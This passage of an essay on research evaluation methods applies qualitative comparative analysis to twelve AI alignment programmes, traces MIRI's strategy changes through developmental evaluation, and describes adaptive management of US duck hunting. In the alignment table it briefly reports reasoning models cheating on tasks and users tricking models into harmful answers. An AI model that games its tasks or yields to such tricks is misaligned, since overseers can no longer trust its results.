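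All ten successful projects had credibility, but so did seven of the ten failures, which gives it a coverage of only 10/17, or 0.59. Demand from users was a better guide, because eight of the ten projects that users had asked for succeeded. "Influence on wider debate" is almost a form of uptake, so it explains little.

The two combinations with one project each are weaker still. Read literally, the coastal example implies that ignoring the needs of policy helped, which Scholz and colleagues say needs further thought. More likely, one odd project was left over and the software produced a description that fitted only that project.

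The team also made several choices that could have improved the fit, so a perfect fit to 20 projects is less impressive than it sounds. It dropped two measures of the political environment because they "behaved contrary to logic", and after a first analysis it raised the thresholds for two other conditions. It set a low threshold for uptake, so that continuing work informed by the research could count. Scholz and colleagues report all these choices openly and recommend treating QCA as one piece of evidence among others.

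### Coding the alignment programmes

Suppose a foundation wants to know what gets alignment research used. The outcome is that at least two frontier developers use the work in training their models or in deciding whether to release them. There are three conditions:

- Problem: when the method was ready to try, it offered a solution to a problem that developers already had.
- Insider: the people who did the main early work were at a frontier developer.
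- Test: researchers could check cheaply, and with a number, whether it worked.

The author assigned the codes in the table from public information, already knowing which programmes had succeeded. The codes illustrate the method and are not a finding about the field. Developers may also use methods they don't disclose.

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks that have fooled it. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Unlearning means trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Weak-to-strong generalisation means training a strong model on a weaker model's answers, to simulate people supervising AI more capable than themselves. In debate, two models argue opposite sides while a person judges. In moral judgement tests, researchers ask models about situations on which most people agree. Formal verification means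 trying to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification, and agent foundations is the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason.

| Programme | Problem | Insider | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 1: GPT-3 often ignored customers' instructions | 1: OpenAI and DeepMind | 1: how often people prefer the answers | 1: standard practice |
| AI-written feedback | 1: human labels are slow and costly | 1: Anthropic | 1: same comparisons as RLHF | 1: Anthropic and OpenAI |
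| Adversarial training | 1: users could trick models into harmful answers | 1: Google, then other developers | 1: share of attacks that succeed | 1: Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 1: reasoning models cheated on tasks | 1: OpenAI | 0: hard to tell whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning | 1: Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Capability evaluations | 1: developers had to judge whether a release was safe | 0: ARC Evals | 1: share of tasks completed | 1: part of several companies' safety policies |
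| Unlearning | 1: developers wanted models not to help with weapons | 0: mostly universities and non-profits | 1: scores on questions about dangerous subjects | 0: no public sign that two developers rely on it |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | 0: people could still supervise the models of the time | 1: OpenAI | 1: how much of the strong model's ability the training brings out | 0: still research |
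| Sparse autoencoders | 0: no release depended on a full account of a model's workings | 1: Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 0: no agreed measure of a good explanation | 0: Google DeepMind gave them lower priority |
| Debate | 0: aimed at questions too hard for people to check | 1: OpenAI | 0: needs many careful trials with human judges | 0: still research |
| Moral judgement tests | 0: developers were not trying to fix this | 0: mostly universities | 1: share of correct answers | 0: no public sign of such use |
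| Formal verification | 0: developers did not need proofs | 0: mostly universities | 0: nobody can fully specify safe behaviour for a language model | 0: not practical for large models |
| Agent foundations | 0: concerns idealised future systems | 0: Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 0: no experiment to run | 0: no direct use |

### From twelve programmes to one rule

Grouping the programmes by their codes gives the truth table.

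| Problem | Insider | Test | Programmes | Successes | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | RLHF, AI-written feedback, adversarial training | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Chain-of-thought monitoring | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Capability evaluations, unlearning | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | None | – | – |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Weak-to-strong generalisation | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Sparse autoencoders, debate | 0 of 2 | 0 |
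| 0 | 0 | 1 | Moral judgement tests | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Formal verification, agent foundations | 0 of 2 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.75, only the top two rows count as successes. They differ only in "Test", so that condition drops out:

(Problem AND Insider AND Test) OR (Problem AND Insider AND NOT Test) = Problem AND Insider

All four programmes that fit this rule succeeded, so its consistency is 4/4, or 1. It accounts for every success except capability evaluations, four of the five, so its coverage is 0.8. "Problem" also looks necessary, since all five successes had it. Its coverage as a necessary condition is 5/6, or 0.83.

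This rule depends on comparing successes with failures, so a logic model of any single programme couldn't have produced it. Three programmes with insiders behind them went unused, as did three with a cheap test. But four successes out of four is weak evidence, because if 65% of all such programmes succeeded, all four would succeed about 18% of the time.

Capability evaluations and unlearning are coded the same on all three conditions but have opposite outcomes. When this happens, an evaluator should go back to the cases and look for a missing condition. One candidate is whether the work requires changing the model. A company can run an evaluation without doing so, whereas unlearning changes the model and may damage its other abilities. This is plausible, but any two programmes differ in some way that could be added as a condition to separate them.

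### Changing one code

The code for unlearning's "Problem" is debatable. Developers already trained models to refuse dangerous requests and used filters to catch others, so one could say that they had no unsolved problem that called for removing the knowledge itself. If "Problem" becomes 0, unlearning moves to the row with moral judgement tests, and capability evaluations have a row to themselves with a consistency of 1. Three rows now count as successes, and they simplify to:

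(Problem AND Insider) OR (Problem AND Test)

There are now two routes to adoption. Developers adopt a solution to one of their existing problems if it comes from insiders or if it can be tested with few resources. Each route covers four of the five successes, and three successes fit both. Together, the routes cover all five with perfect consistency.

The recoding also makes the empty row important. The table has no programme in which outsiders addressed an existing problem without a cheap test. If the evaluator assumes that such a programme would have succeeded, the solution shrinks to "Problem" alone. QCA users call this the parsimonious solution, because it fills empty rows in whatever way gives the shortest answer. The conservative solution makes no assumptions about empty rows and keeps both routes. An intermediate solution fills an empty row only where theory supports it. Here it would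 also keep both routes, since there is little reason to expect outsiders without a cheap test to succeed.

Recoding the capability evaluations programme would shift the result the other way. Developers built many of these evaluations themselves, so one could reasonably code the programme as insider work. If unlearning kept its original code, the rule "Problem AND Insider" would then cover all five successes, and being an insider would look necessary for success. A foundation that funds only outside researchers would draw opposite conclusions from these two defensible changes.

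### Does QCA find patterns in noise?

The best-known attack on the method is Lucas and Szatrowski's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis in Critical Perspective* (2014). They tested QCA on data whose causes they knew and found that it routinely picked out irrelevant conditions. The political scientist Ingo Rohlfing quotes their verdict that QCA is "a nonanalytic means to identify asymmetric causal illusions", though he also mentions a notorious mistake in their first simulation.

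Krogslund, Choi and Poertner, in *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground* (2015), ran a similar test on three published studies. They added a random variable to each data set and reran the analysis many times with different cut-offs. The random variable became part of the explanation in 75.2% of results for a study of welfare spending in South Korea, 99% for one of trade reform in Latin America, and 100% for one of European foreign policy.

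The alignment table is small enough to show how this happens. Add a condition that can't matter, such as whether a programme's name begins with a letter from A to M. Capability evaluations have it and unlearning doesn't, so the alphabet removes the contradiction between them. The conservative solution becomes:

(Problem AND Insider AND Test) OR (Problem AND Insider AND A–M) OR (Problem AND Test AND A–M)

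This solution has perfect consistency and coverage, so it fits better than the original rule. A foundation would reject it, but only because the alphabet is obviously irrelevant. If the extra condition had been "the lead author was well known", the foundation might have mistaken the solution for a discovery.

*The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Gibson and Vann, 2016) turned the critics' test into a check that researchers can run on their own results. They can run it exactly for the alignment table, because there are only 792 ways to distribute five successes among twelve programmes. In 768 of them (97%), at least one row passes the cut-off, so QCA would nearly always return some explanation. Ignoring rows with only one programme reduces this to 47%. But only 25 of the 792 (about 3%) give a rule as good as the original, meaning one or two conditions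 that at least four programmes share and that always accompany success.

So the critics are right that getting a solution proves almost nothing. An evaluator can still test whether the solution is better than chance would usually produce, and the original rule does fairly well on that test. But the 3% figure can't correct for biased coding. Someone who knows that RLHF succeeded may be quicker to code it as the answer to an existing problem, and reshuffling the outcomes would not reveal that bias.

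*The Usefulness of QCA Under Realist Assumptions* (2014), a reply to Lucas and Szatrowski, argues that they misunderstood the method and started from a different philosophy of science. It defends QCA as a way to find alternative routes to an outcome and to distinguish more finely between necessary and sufficient causes. These are good reasons to use QCA to suggest explanations, but an evaluator would still need other evidence that a suggested route is real.

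### Empty rows and moving cut-offs

Each added condition doubles the number of rows. Scholz and colleagues dropped two conditions and first ran their analysis with the remaining 11, which gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 rows for 20 projects, so at least 2,028 were empty. They later cut the list to eight, which still gives 256. With so many rows, many projects are likely to be the only one in their row. A row with a single project scores either 1 or 0 and can't contain contradictory outcomes, so the solution can fit the data perfectly even if the conditions explain nothing.

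Researchers don't agree on how to treat the empty rows. Schneider and Wagemann propose an improvement on the standard choice between parsimonious, intermediate and conservative solutions, but Cooper and Glaesser find problems with the improved version too. Collecting more cases would fill some rows, but larger data sets tend to contain more errors. *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis* uses simulations to show that QCA can be very sensitive to such errors, yet often needs a large data set to recover even a simple causal pattern.

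Results also depend on the cut-offs. When Krogslund and colleagues raised the consistency cut-off in the Latin American study from 0.75 to 0.77, weak economic growth became part of the explanation. In the alignment table, requiring at least two programmes per row would exclude chain-of-thought monitoring. The conservative rule would then become "Problem AND Insider AND Test", and a test that needs few resources would look essential.

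Thiem, Spöhel and Duşa answer some of these criticisms in *Enhancing Sensitivity Diagnostics for Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2016). They say it is unreasonable to count a row as a success when most of its cases failed, as Krogslund and colleagues did when they tried cut-offs below 0.5. Those low cut-offs may explain part of the trouble with random variables, but not all of it, since the random variable appeared in every result in the European study.

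Thiem and colleagues also measured how errors affect the results, using data on 16 wealthy democracies and four conditions for a generous welfare state. Reversing one country's outcome left the conservative solution unchanged 75% of the time, while reversing two changed it for 64 of the 120 possible pairs. The alignment table is more fragile, since reversing the outcome of any one of seven of the twelve programmes changes the rule, which therefore stays the same only 42% of the time.

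Their other objection is that critics treat every change in a solution as a contradiction, even when one solution only adds to the other. Changing the code for unlearning, for example, left the original rule, "Problem AND Insider", true and added a second route. Logically, this is a fair point. But a foundation deciding whether to fund people outside the big companies needs to know whether that second route exists, and the finding depended on one debatable code.

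Some precautions would make the result more trustworthy. Krogslund and colleagues don't go as far as telling researchers to abandon the method, but they recommend showing results for many cut-offs before defending any of them. Ragin (2024), in *QCA Research Notes*, has a chapter on documenting how researchers set their scores. It can also help to add a second method, as Befani did in *Multiple Pathways to Policy Impact*, which used both statistics and a form of QCA to test one theory of how campaign groups come to use research.

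The most useful way to improve the alignment table would be to add more programmes by outsiders who had a cheap test for a problem developers already faced. The table has only two, with opposite outcomes. The person coding the new programmes should not know which ones developers adopted. If developers had adopted most of them, the foundation would have good reason to believe in the second route. If they had adopted few, capability evaluations would look like an exception.

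## Developmental evaluation: the changing agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Developmental evaluation suits organisations that are still working out what to do, whereas qualitative comparative analysis needs a settled outcome to score. The evaluator joins the team, supplies evidence quickly enough to affect decisions, and records what the team changed and why. One such organisation is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit best known for agent foundations. In the table of alignment programmes, agent foundations counted as a failure because no developer uses it directly. But MIRI has changed its main line of work twice since then, and by 2024 it was asking governments to halt the most advanced AI development.

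### A client who refused to stand still

Patton (2010), in *Developmental Evaluation*, traces the approach to a five-year contract with a leadership programme for small towns in Minnesota. He spent the first half on formative evaluation, which helps staff improve a programme. The second half was for summative evaluation, which assesses whether it works. He then told the staff that they had to stop changing the programme, because he could only credit results to it if it stayed the same for every group.

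The staff were aghast. Immigrants were moving in, the internet was arriving, and small towns were becoming part of regional networks. The director said he would never want a summative evaluation if it meant standardising the programme, and asked whether evaluators had anything to offer besides formative and summative evaluation. Patton made up the term "developmental evaluation" on the spot. He and two colleagues joined the programme's design team for more than six years, used a different evaluation design each year, and never wrote a final report. The foundation's board instead used their record of what the programme had tried and achieved to decide whether to keep funding it. Patton first published the idea in 1994.

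He distinguishes development from improvement. Rewriting a confusing exercise improves a course, while developing it could mean moving it online, which may require new content and a new idea of success. Using data quickly is not enough to count as development. Police who send more patrols wherever crime is rising do that, but they aren't developing anything. They would be developing something if they set up a task force against a gang and kept changing its methods as the gang reacted.

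Patton also wants evaluators to question the assumptions behind a problem, which he calls double-loop learning. Early in the Iraq War, military surgeons were having considerable success saving soldiers' sight. They could have kept improving their surgery, but they asked why there were so many eye injuries and learned that soldiers found their protective goggles too ugly to wear. The surgeons recommended a better-looking pair, and the injury rate fell.

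### Five purposes and eight principles

Patton gives developmental evaluation five uses:

1. Adapting a programme as conditions change, as in Minnesota.
2. Fitting a principle that worked elsewhere to a new place.
3. Responding to a sudden crisis, such as a natural disaster.
4. Working on an idea until it is stable enough for formative and then summative evaluation.
5. Following change in a whole system, or adapting an innovation as it spreads.

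Most alignment research probably starts with the fourth use. A logic model becomes useful again once a method is stable enough to test the same way several times.

Patton (2016), in *State of the Art and Practice of Developmental Evaluation*, adds eight principles: a developmental purpose, rigour, a focus on use, innovation, a complexity perspective, systems thinking, co-creation and timely feedback. Focus on use means designing the evaluation for particular people with a particular decision to make. Co-creation means those people help design it. Systems thinking covers how the parts of a system affect one another, whose viewpoint the evaluation takes, and what it leaves out.

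Evaluators can apply the principles without a set procedure and with any method, including randomised trials and outcome harvesting. Patton asks only that a reader of the evaluation can see how each principle shaped it. This test is loose, and he reports an experienced practitioner's view that most people who say they are doing developmental evaluation are not. He drew up the list after reading the case studies in his book, so those cases can't show that following the principles leads to better results.

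Patton says the approach suits few situations. He advises against it where leaders won't hear bad news, where funders need a high degree of certainty, or where people have no time to take part. He also warns that staff may use it as an excuse not to plan at all.

### One turn of the cycle

Suppose again that a foundation pays two researchers for a year to make a language model less likely to mislead its users. After six months their training method isn't working, but three other groups have asked for their test questions. A developmental evaluator might take them through these steps:

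1. Question. The team and the evaluator agree on what they need to decide, which is whether to continue with the method or turn to the tests.
2. Quick data. The evaluator calls the three groups and goes through the results of the last ten experiments. Patton expects findings within a day or two, or a couple of weeks at most.
3. Joint interpretation. Two of the groups want to test models before release, and the third only wanted an example for a course. None of the experiments worked on a larger model. One researcher still thinks that more data would help, so the evaluator asks what result would change her mind.
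4. Decision. The evaluator sets out the options with their costs and likely consequences. The researchers choose to spend most of their time on the tests and give the method three more months.
5. Record. The evaluator writes down the date, the evidence, the rejected options, the researcher's disagreement and the result that would end work on the method.

The evaluator then checks that the team did what it decided, and the cycle starts again with a new question, such as whether different groups get the same scores from the tests. Under the original logic model, the evaluator would have correctly recorded a failed method and no adoption, but that would have been little help in deciding how to spend the next six months.

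### Three pilots at the US aid agency

The fullest study of the approach, from the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), is the DEPA-MERL Consortium's *Advancing the Use of Developmental Evaluation* (2020). It covers three pilots between 2016 and 2019, each with a full-time evaluator. One worked with Family Care First, an initiative to reduce the number of Cambodian children growing up outside families. Another, according to USAID's *Developmental Evaluation Pilot*, spent 22 months with seven teams that were trying to get innovations more widely used. The third, with a food security bureau that was being reorganised, was attempted but not carried through.

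Researchers at the University of Michigan harvested 39 outcomes from the first two pilots. In 25 cases, people acted on what the evaluator had found. In eight, the evaluator shared a finding or recommendation but people did not act on it, and in six the evaluator only documented something new. The most common kind of outcome, 14 of the 39, was better operations, such as refined activities, new procedures and updated branding. These changes are useful, but many sound more like improvement than development in Patton's sense.

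The researchers also surveyed 30 people who had worked with the evaluators. Of those who answered, 96% would recommend the approach, but 52% didn't know whether it had been cost-effective. One called it "an expensive and time-consuming tool that should be used judiciously". The evaluator's skill was among the factors that helped most. The biggest obstacles were the programmes' leadership and USAID's internal workings. Evaluators even had trouble getting clearance to enter the buildings.

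The DEPA-MERL Consortium concludes that the approach can work at USAID if leaders support it, the evaluator is right for the team and the programme is free to change. That seems fair, but the evidence for it is weak. The Michigan researchers belonged to the consortium that ran the pilots. They lacked the time and money to harvest outcomes from the failed pilot, so the 39 outcomes come only from pilots where the approach had got going. There were also no comparison teams, and a team with a capable full-time adviser but no special method might have made many of the same changes.

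### MIRI's changes of direction

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, the founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such AI safe. Under a logic model fixed in 2000, faster AI progress would still have counted as success after that change.

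From 2013, MIRI concentrated on agent foundations. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote its first technical agenda, which *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* introduces. A typical problem is how a reasoner can model a world it is part of, with no sharp boundary between the two. The table covers the three changes since then.

| Change | What a fixed logic model would have recorded | What a developmental evaluator would have asked | Evidence MIRI gave |
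|---|---|---|---|
| 2017: a new, more practical research programme | An unfinished mathematical agenda; donations above target | What result, and by when, would show that the new work is succeeding? | Signs that advanced AI might arrive sooner |
| 2020: retreat from that programme | Money spent, papers published, no use by developers | Did the execution fail, or the theory? | Slow progress, and its leaders' loss of hope |
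| 2023–24: communications and policy first | Less research; articles and meetings that no box allows for | Who is acting differently because of MIRI? | Stronger AI models, and a receptive public |

### 2017: a reason to hurry

In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, senior staff say they had come to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, sooner than before. One reason they give is that AI research had become visibly more exciting and better funded. MIRI's new research relied much more on programming. Soares later described the work that most excited him as a search for a new basis for AI that people could align, one that did not depend on gradient descent, the repeated small corrections developers use to train neural networks.

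Shorter timelines are a good reason to drop slow work, but a weaker reason to start looking for an alternative to the technique the whole industry was using, since that could easily take longer. An evaluator present for the decision should have raised this, and MIRI may well have had an answer. But the public can't see most of the argument or the results, because MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that it would keep new research private by default.

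According to the *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), that year's fundraiser passed its third and final target. The next one raised $946,981 from 345 donors, short of its second target of $1.2 million (MIRI, 2018). MIRI aimed to hire ten researchers over 2018 and 2019, and had added two by late 2018. A logic model would have recorded this funding and hiring accurately without measuring the quality of the research.

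MIRI had a habit of forecasting its own research progress, which an evaluator could have built on. In *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Scott Garrabrant takes over from Soares the job of forecasting how much progress the institute would make in each research area that year. These forecasts would have been useful to an evaluator because a missed forecast is harder to explain away than an unmet hope. For the secret work, an evaluator could have kept the forecasts sealed until the end of each year.

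### 2020: "largely failed"

In December 2019 MIRI still saw "steady progress" in the new programme, although it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to make it their main work. They thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive.

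MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year and published, among other things, a new mathematical description of agents and a theory of how to reason when none of one's hypotheses is true. But it warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole. A funder counting papers would have seen a productive year and missed the failure of MIRI's largest project.

A different logic model might have done better. If MIRI had promised a working demonstration by the end of 2019, missing that target would have forced it to reconsider its plan a year earlier. Some fixed milestones are therefore worth having even when the plan is likely to change.

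Soares didn't know whether the project had failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. The cause affects whether to try again, which makes sense after poor execution but not if the theory is flawed. MIRI hedged, with some staff leaving, some trying to rescue the work and others exploring new ideas. An evaluator would have asked those attempting the rescue what they expected to show and by when.

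MIRI said that losing confidence in its own approach hadn't made it any less pessimistic about everyone else's. Yet OpenAI had just improved a language model's summaries with RLHF, using the kind of machine learning MIRI had tried to avoid. MIRI could reply, as it later did about most of the field, that such work misses the hardest parts of the problem. It might have been right, but someone also needed to ask the double-loop question of what evidence would show that it was wrong.

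MIRI attributed the timing of this realisation to its researchers' living arrangements. During the pandemic, many of them had moved into shared houses in the countryside, where they found that they got feedback sooner and changed course more often. Stepping back from the 2017 programme was the biggest of these changes.

### 2023 and after: asking governments to stop

After two years of looking for better plans, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research in 2023 and explained the change in January 2024. Bourgon says that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, which made a technical solution in time seem even less likely. The public had also taken the risk more seriously than MIRI expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and the heads of leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.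 Senators invited Bourgon to a forum where the majority leader began by asking guests how likely they thought doom was.

This is better evidence than MIRI gave in 2017, because outsiders can check most of it. But it is mainly evidence of attention, and most of it would not count in an outcome harvest. MIRI's goal was far more demanding than getting attention. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) describes the goal as convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

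Bourgon's update includes a dissent from his colleague Lisa Thiergart, who argued that MIRI's long-term strength was research, and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. One reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research. A developmental evaluator would track this as a possible side effect, for instance by asking new researchers why they chose their topics and asking people who had left the field why they did so.

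By December 2024, MIRI (2024) thought an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research. Its work in 2025 followed from that view. Its governance team published a research agenda on avoiding extinction, which is listed on the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page. In September, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. When public alarm about AI surged in September 2026, an evaluator could have asked politicians who took up the cause where they first heard the argument, to find out whether MIRI's earlier campaigning had made them more receptive.

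### Independence, and goals that move

MIRI's own leaders made all these judgements, without a developmental evaluator. Having one might not have made the judgements more objective. The DEPA-MERL Consortium recommends including evaluators in team outings, copying them in on emails and letting them help carry out changes. An evaluator who has done all this risks disappointing colleagues and has their own decisions to defend. The consortium wants evaluators to care about the team's success while staying independent enough to be objective, but doing both for years is hard. Patton says the evaluator's credibility depends on mutual respect, and that innovators answer above all to their own values. A donor outside the team has little reason to be satisfied with that. Patton also observes that visionary leaders surround themselves with believers and tend to avoid criticism, and an evaluator on the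 team could become another believer.

Changing goals can also hide failure, since a team that drops a target no longer has to report missing it. MIRI's overall aim, that the long-term future should go well, is broad enough to fit almost any strategy. But in 2020 MIRI told its donors plainly that its main project had failed, and it held no formal fundraiser that winter. Soares's verdict is more believable because he was judging his own work and had an incentive to be kinder to it.

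Defenders of the approach can reply that an outsider can audit a record of each decision and its reasons. MIRI's public statements partly provide such a record. They give dates, reasons and options, and in 2024 they include a dissent. They also include a forecast that can be checked. In autumn 2023, a poll of most MIRI researchers gave a median of nine years until AGI.

But two gaps would limit an audit. Most of the research from 2017 to 2020 is private, so an outsider can't tell whether the theory or the execution was at fault. And the 2024 strategy doesn't include any criteria for what would count against it. Bourgon calls policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" and prefers them because every other plan looks worse. If governments never agree to stop, the outcome will match what MIRI expected and give nobody a reason to reconsider. MIRI could fix this by naming some earlier signs of progress,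 such as a major government proposing an agreement, and setting a date to review the strategy if none has appeared.

Dividing the work would answer much of the objection about independence. The evaluator inside the team would keep the record, and every year or two someone with no ties to the team would check it, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. USAID did part of this by having a different organisation study the evaluators, but that organisation belonged to the same consortium.

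A well-audited record can show that MIRI had good reasons for each change, but it can't answer a donor's main question, which is whether MIRI's $7.4 million would have done more good elsewhere in 2020. Patton dismisses counterfactuals as meaningless in complex situations because too many things vary at once, but a donor choosing between MIRI and another group needs one.

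## Adaptive management and problem-driven iteration: hunting rules and state reform as models for research strategy

Adaptive management is a method for making the same kind of decision repeatedly without knowing how the managed system works. Managers write down rival models of the system, note what each one predicts before they act, and afterwards put more trust in the models that predicted well. An evaluator inside MIRI could have recorded why the institute changed course, but a record of reasons doesn't show which side of an argument was right, something predictions made in advance can sometimes do.

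The ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues set out adaptive management in a 1978 book, and Carl Walters developed its mathematics in a 1986 book. Nobody can run a controlled trial on a whole fishery or forest, so they proposed learning from management decisions instead.

Adaptive management can be passive or active. In the passive form, managers choose whatever looks best on current evidence and learn from the result. In the active form, they also consider what they would learn from each option, and may accept a worse result now to make better decisions later. Suppose a fishery has taken the same share of its salmon for decades. Nobody knows whether a larger stock would produce more fish, because the stock has never been larger. A passive manager may keep fishing at the usual rate indefinitely, while an active one might cut the catch for several years to find out.

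### How the United States sets its duck seasons

Every year the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service decides how long states may allow duck hunting and how many ducks each hunter may take per day. It chooses among a few packages of rules, such as restrictive, moderate and liberal. It adopted adaptive management for these decisions in 1995, soon after what the Harvest Management Working Group's *2022 Annual Meeting Report* (2022) calls a political controversy.

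Biologists had long disagreed about whether hunting reduces the number of ducks. Some thought deaths from hunting were additive, so every bird shot was an extra loss. Others thought they were compensatory, because fewer of the remaining birds would die of natural causes. Biologists also disagreed about how much crowding reduces breeding. The Service combined the two views on each question to make four models of the mallards that breed in the middle of the continent.

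If k is the share of birds killed by hunting, the models of survival for adult males are:

additive: survival = 0.79 × (1 − k)

compensatory: survival = 0.65, as long as k is no more than 0.35

The breeding models predict R, the number of young females per adult female in autumn, from P, the number of ponds on the Canadian prairies, and N, the number of breeding mallards, both in millions:

weak effect of crowding: R = 0.7166 + 0.1083P − 0.0373N

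strong effect of crowding: R = 1.1390 + 0.1376P − 0.1131N

With 5 million ponds and 7 million mallards, the two breeding models predict similar values, 1.00 and 1.04. With 11 million mallards, they predict 0.85 and 0.58.

The choice of model affects how much hunting the Service can allow. The rules need to be most cautious if deaths are additive and crowding has a weak effect. If deaths are compensatory, the Service can allow liberal hunting at any population size, because hunting at those levels doesn't change the population.

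Each model has a weight, which is the probability that it is the best of the four. The yearly cycle has four steps:

1. The Service finds the best rules for the current number of mallards and ponds, given the current weights.
2. Each model predicts the next breeding population.
3. Survey crews count ducks and ponds.
4. The Service raises the weights of the models that came closest and lowers the others.

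The last step uses Bayes' theorem:

new weight = (old weight × L) / (sum of old weight × L over all the models)

Here L, the likelihood, is how probable the actual count was if the model is right. Suppose one model predicts 9 million mallards, another predicts 10.5 million, and the crews count 10 million. The Service estimated the typical prediction error at about 17%. With errors that large, one count shifts the weights only slightly. If the two models started at 50% each, the one that predicted 10.5 million would rise to only about 54%.

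### How the weights moved

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service gave all four models equal weights in 1995. The table combines them in pairs. The later figures come from the Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2003), its report of the same name for the 2007 season, and its report on the weights after the 2019 count.

| Year | Weak effect of crowding | Additive deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 50% | 50% |
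| 2003 | 91% | 58% |
| 2007 | 90% | 60% |
| 2019 | Over 99% | 72% |

The Service had almost settled the question about crowding, but the older argument about hunting was still open after 24 years. This is probably because the weather moved the population between 6.3 and 11.9 million, so the breeding models often made different predictions, while the Service chose liberal hunting rules year after year. At the hunting levels those rules produce, the survival models make similar predictions. If hunting kills 14% of adult males, the additive model predicts that 68% survive the year and the compensatory model predicts 65%. With no hunting, the figures are 79% and 65%.

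The Service would therefore have learned most from a closed season. But the yearly cycle is close to passive adaptive management, and in 2003 the Service agreed, at the request of the regional flyway councils, to rule out closed seasons unless mallard numbers were low. This may have been sensible, because liberal rules probably looked best under most of the models while mallards were plentiful. Closing a season to find out which model was right would then have deprived hunters of that season without changing what they could do afterwards.

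The weights compare the models only with one another, so a model can gain weight just by being less wrong than the rest. All four models underestimated the change in the population between 1998 and 1999, which the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service took as a possible sign that they all lacked some important factor. The Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2002) describes an overhaul that corrected an 11% bias in the models' growth rates, though the Service never found the source of the bias. The report also warns that a model can predict well for reasons that have little to do with the biology it is supposed to represent.

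A single model had replaced the four by the time of the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management Hunting Season Report 2024*. Managers use it to estimate how strongly hunting affects survival, rather than to decide which of two extremes is right. This seems an improvement, since the actual effect may well lie between them.

### Whether the ducks are better off

Adaptive management has made the yearly decision more orderly. In 2020 and 2021 the pandemic stopped the main surveys, and the Service used its models to predict the missing counts. The Atlantic Flyway's representatives told the Harvest Management Working Group that this let officials set seasons without current data and without lawsuits. Without agreed models, a negotiation might have gone much worse.

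The effect on the ducks is harder to judge. HuntingLife, citing the conservation group Ducks Unlimited, puts the 2026 mallard count at 5.9 million, 26% below the long-term average. Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* nevertheless predicts that the Service will recommend liberal rules again for 2027–28. Its panellists blamed drought and wetland loss, which they thought mattered far more than hunting. They may be right, but the claim is difficult to test because the rules have been similar for decades. Nobody knows how many mallards there would be if the Service had kept its old way of setting the rules.

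Two of the programme's specialists argued at the 2022 meeting that it had become rigid and vulnerable to shocks such as budget cuts. Members discussed how to halve the cost of monitoring. An attempt to rethink the whole system had stalled after the Pacific Flyway objected that it was unwarranted and poorly defined.

### Why so few programmes get this far

Most attempts at adaptive management never complete a cycle. In a 2013 review, Martin Westgate and two colleagues found 1,336 articles on adaptive management, but only 61 claimed to put it into practice. Those 61 articles described 54 projects, only 13 of which had published monitoring data. Some managers may have practised adaptive management without publishing their work, so the review probably understates how common it is, though hardly by enough to change that conclusion.

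Walters reached a similar conclusion about his own idea in 2007. He knew of more than 100 attempts, and in most of them the planned experiment never started. He blamed a lack of money for monitoring, officials' reluctance to admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of leading such a programme. Duck hunting avoided these problems better than most. The Service already had long-running surveys and had to make a decision every year, and hunters and officials cared about the same number.

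### When institutions copy the form of success

Governments attempting reform rarely have an agreed number to track or four models to compare. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2012), in *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)*, proposed a looser method for them. They argue that many reforms in developing countries fail because of isomorphic mimicry, in which a government changes how it looks but not what it does. The term comes from biology, where some harmless snakes gain protection by resembling venomous ones. A state might pass a model procurement law while officials keep choosing suppliers as before.

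Donors can keep this going. If money and approval arrive without any improvement in performance, a government has little reason to attempt the harder changes. Andrews and his co-authors call the result a capability trap. Their alternative has four principles, each of which departs from usual practice:

- Start from a problem that local people have identified and defined, instead of importing a "best practice" solution.
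- Give people permission to experiment, and build on the attempts that do unusually well. Donors more often design a project and require staff to carry it out as written.
- Learn from each attempt quickly, without waiting for an evaluation at the end.
- Involve many people, so that the reform is legitimate and workable, instead of relying on a few outside experts.

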